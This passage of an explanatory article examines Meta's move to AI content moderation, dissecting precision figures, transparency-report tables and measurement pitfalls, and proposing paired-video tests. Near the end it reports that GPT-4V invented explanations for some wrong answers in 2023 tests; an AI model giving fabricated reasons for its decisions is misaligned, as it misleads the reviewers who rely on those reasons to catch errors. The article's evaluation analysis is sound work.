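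Meta plans to use the systems for tasks such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, which may well include videos like the mislabelled cockfights. People will still review some content and make the most consequential decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and switches to it only when it has consistently outperformed existing methods.

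Meta's early results are promising but hard to interpret. In tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI found twice as much violating content as review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. Meta doesn't give the starting rate, so a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 20%, or from 1% to 0.4%. None of the other examples concerns violent video; they cover scams, impersonation and stolen accounts, where much of the evidence lies in text and account activity.

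Meta now publishes the precision of its moderation as a whole, which is the share of removals that were correct. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Social Media Today quotes the first published figures, for the third quarter of 2025, as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. These figures cover human decisions and older software as well as the new models, so they don't measure what the new models contributed.

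Precision doesn't count violations that stay up, so a company can raise it by removing only the clearest cases. Social Media Today similarly points out that a company will naturally make fewer mistakes if it removes far less content.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also gives a much smaller figure. Of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, the company wrongly removed less than 0.1%. This is compatible with a precision of 90%, because Meta removed less than 1% of all items. Of 200 billion items, 0.1% would still be 200 million. The report also mentions a software bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

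### How much a single precision figure can hide

The headline precision figures combine all types of content, so the most common types dominate them. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows how uneven the mix of content types is. It covers the European Union from January to June 2025, before the announced change.

| Type of content | Posts removed | Share of all removals | Removed automatically |
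|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 46.0% | 99.4% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 12.1% | 93.6% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| Violent and graphic content | 26,177 | 0.1% | 43.8% |

Suppose the mix of removals were the same worldwide and 91% of removals were correct in every category. Even if every removal of violent and graphic content became a mistake, overall precision would fall only to 90.9%. Confusing cockfights with car crashes would affect only part of that category.

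In the same six months, Facebook automatically demoted 284,781 posts in the EU as violent or graphic, nearly 11 times as many as it removed. Meta doesn't treat a demotion as a sign that a post broke the rules. Precision covers content that Meta acted on for breaking the rules, so it probably leaves out most of these demotions.

The statistics also depend on who does the measuring. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label samples of removed content, sometimes two people per item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta said in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring and enforcement models both mistake a cockfight for a car crash, the statistics will record the error as a correct decision. When the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, Meta attributed the apparent increase to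 changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

### Context, labels and stated reasons

Vision-language models should avoid some mistakes that older classifiers made. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, describes one in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. A classifier trained to recognise nudity removed an Instagram post that showed symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's rules allow such pictures and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved how its software uses text in images. In one 30-day period in 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the software would previously have removed. A vision-language model can read the words, look at the picture and apply a written exception without a separate fix for each topic.

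Text can also mislead a model. If writing "Adidas" on a picture makes a model more likely to miss the fourth stripe, a caption that says "terrible crash" might make it more likely to see a crash in a dark, shaky video of a cockfight. An operator can check this by giving the model the same video with different captions. If the label changes to match the caption, the model is relying too heavily on the text.

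Open-ended labels help with events that nobody put on a list, but the system still has to match each label to a rule. A model may describe one video as "two roosters fighting", another as "birds in a ring" and a third as "a violent collision". The system must then decide which of these videos break a rule against animal fights. If it does so by choosing from a fixed list of violations, some of the original problem returns.

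A reviewer can check a written reason more easily than a softmax score, and sometimes the mistake is visible in the reason, as with the explanation that a chicken "must" have two legs. But a written reason can also make a mistake more convincing. In the 2023 tests with near-identical pictures, GPT-4V invented explanations for some of its wrong answers. A reviewer who reads that a video shows "broken glass on the road" should look for the glass before accepting the label.

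Pairs of near-identical videos would test a moderation system better than its explanations do. An operator could take 200 videos of crowds at a roadside and film or edit a second version of each, so that one shows a crash and the other a harmless event. A school could film the same student in the same light, holding first a replica gun and then a bag of chips. If the testers counted only the pairs in which the system was right both times, they could see whether it responds to the object or only to the scene around it. The Oversight Board wants outside researchers to have the data needed to assess automated moderation, which would let people outside the company choose the pairs.
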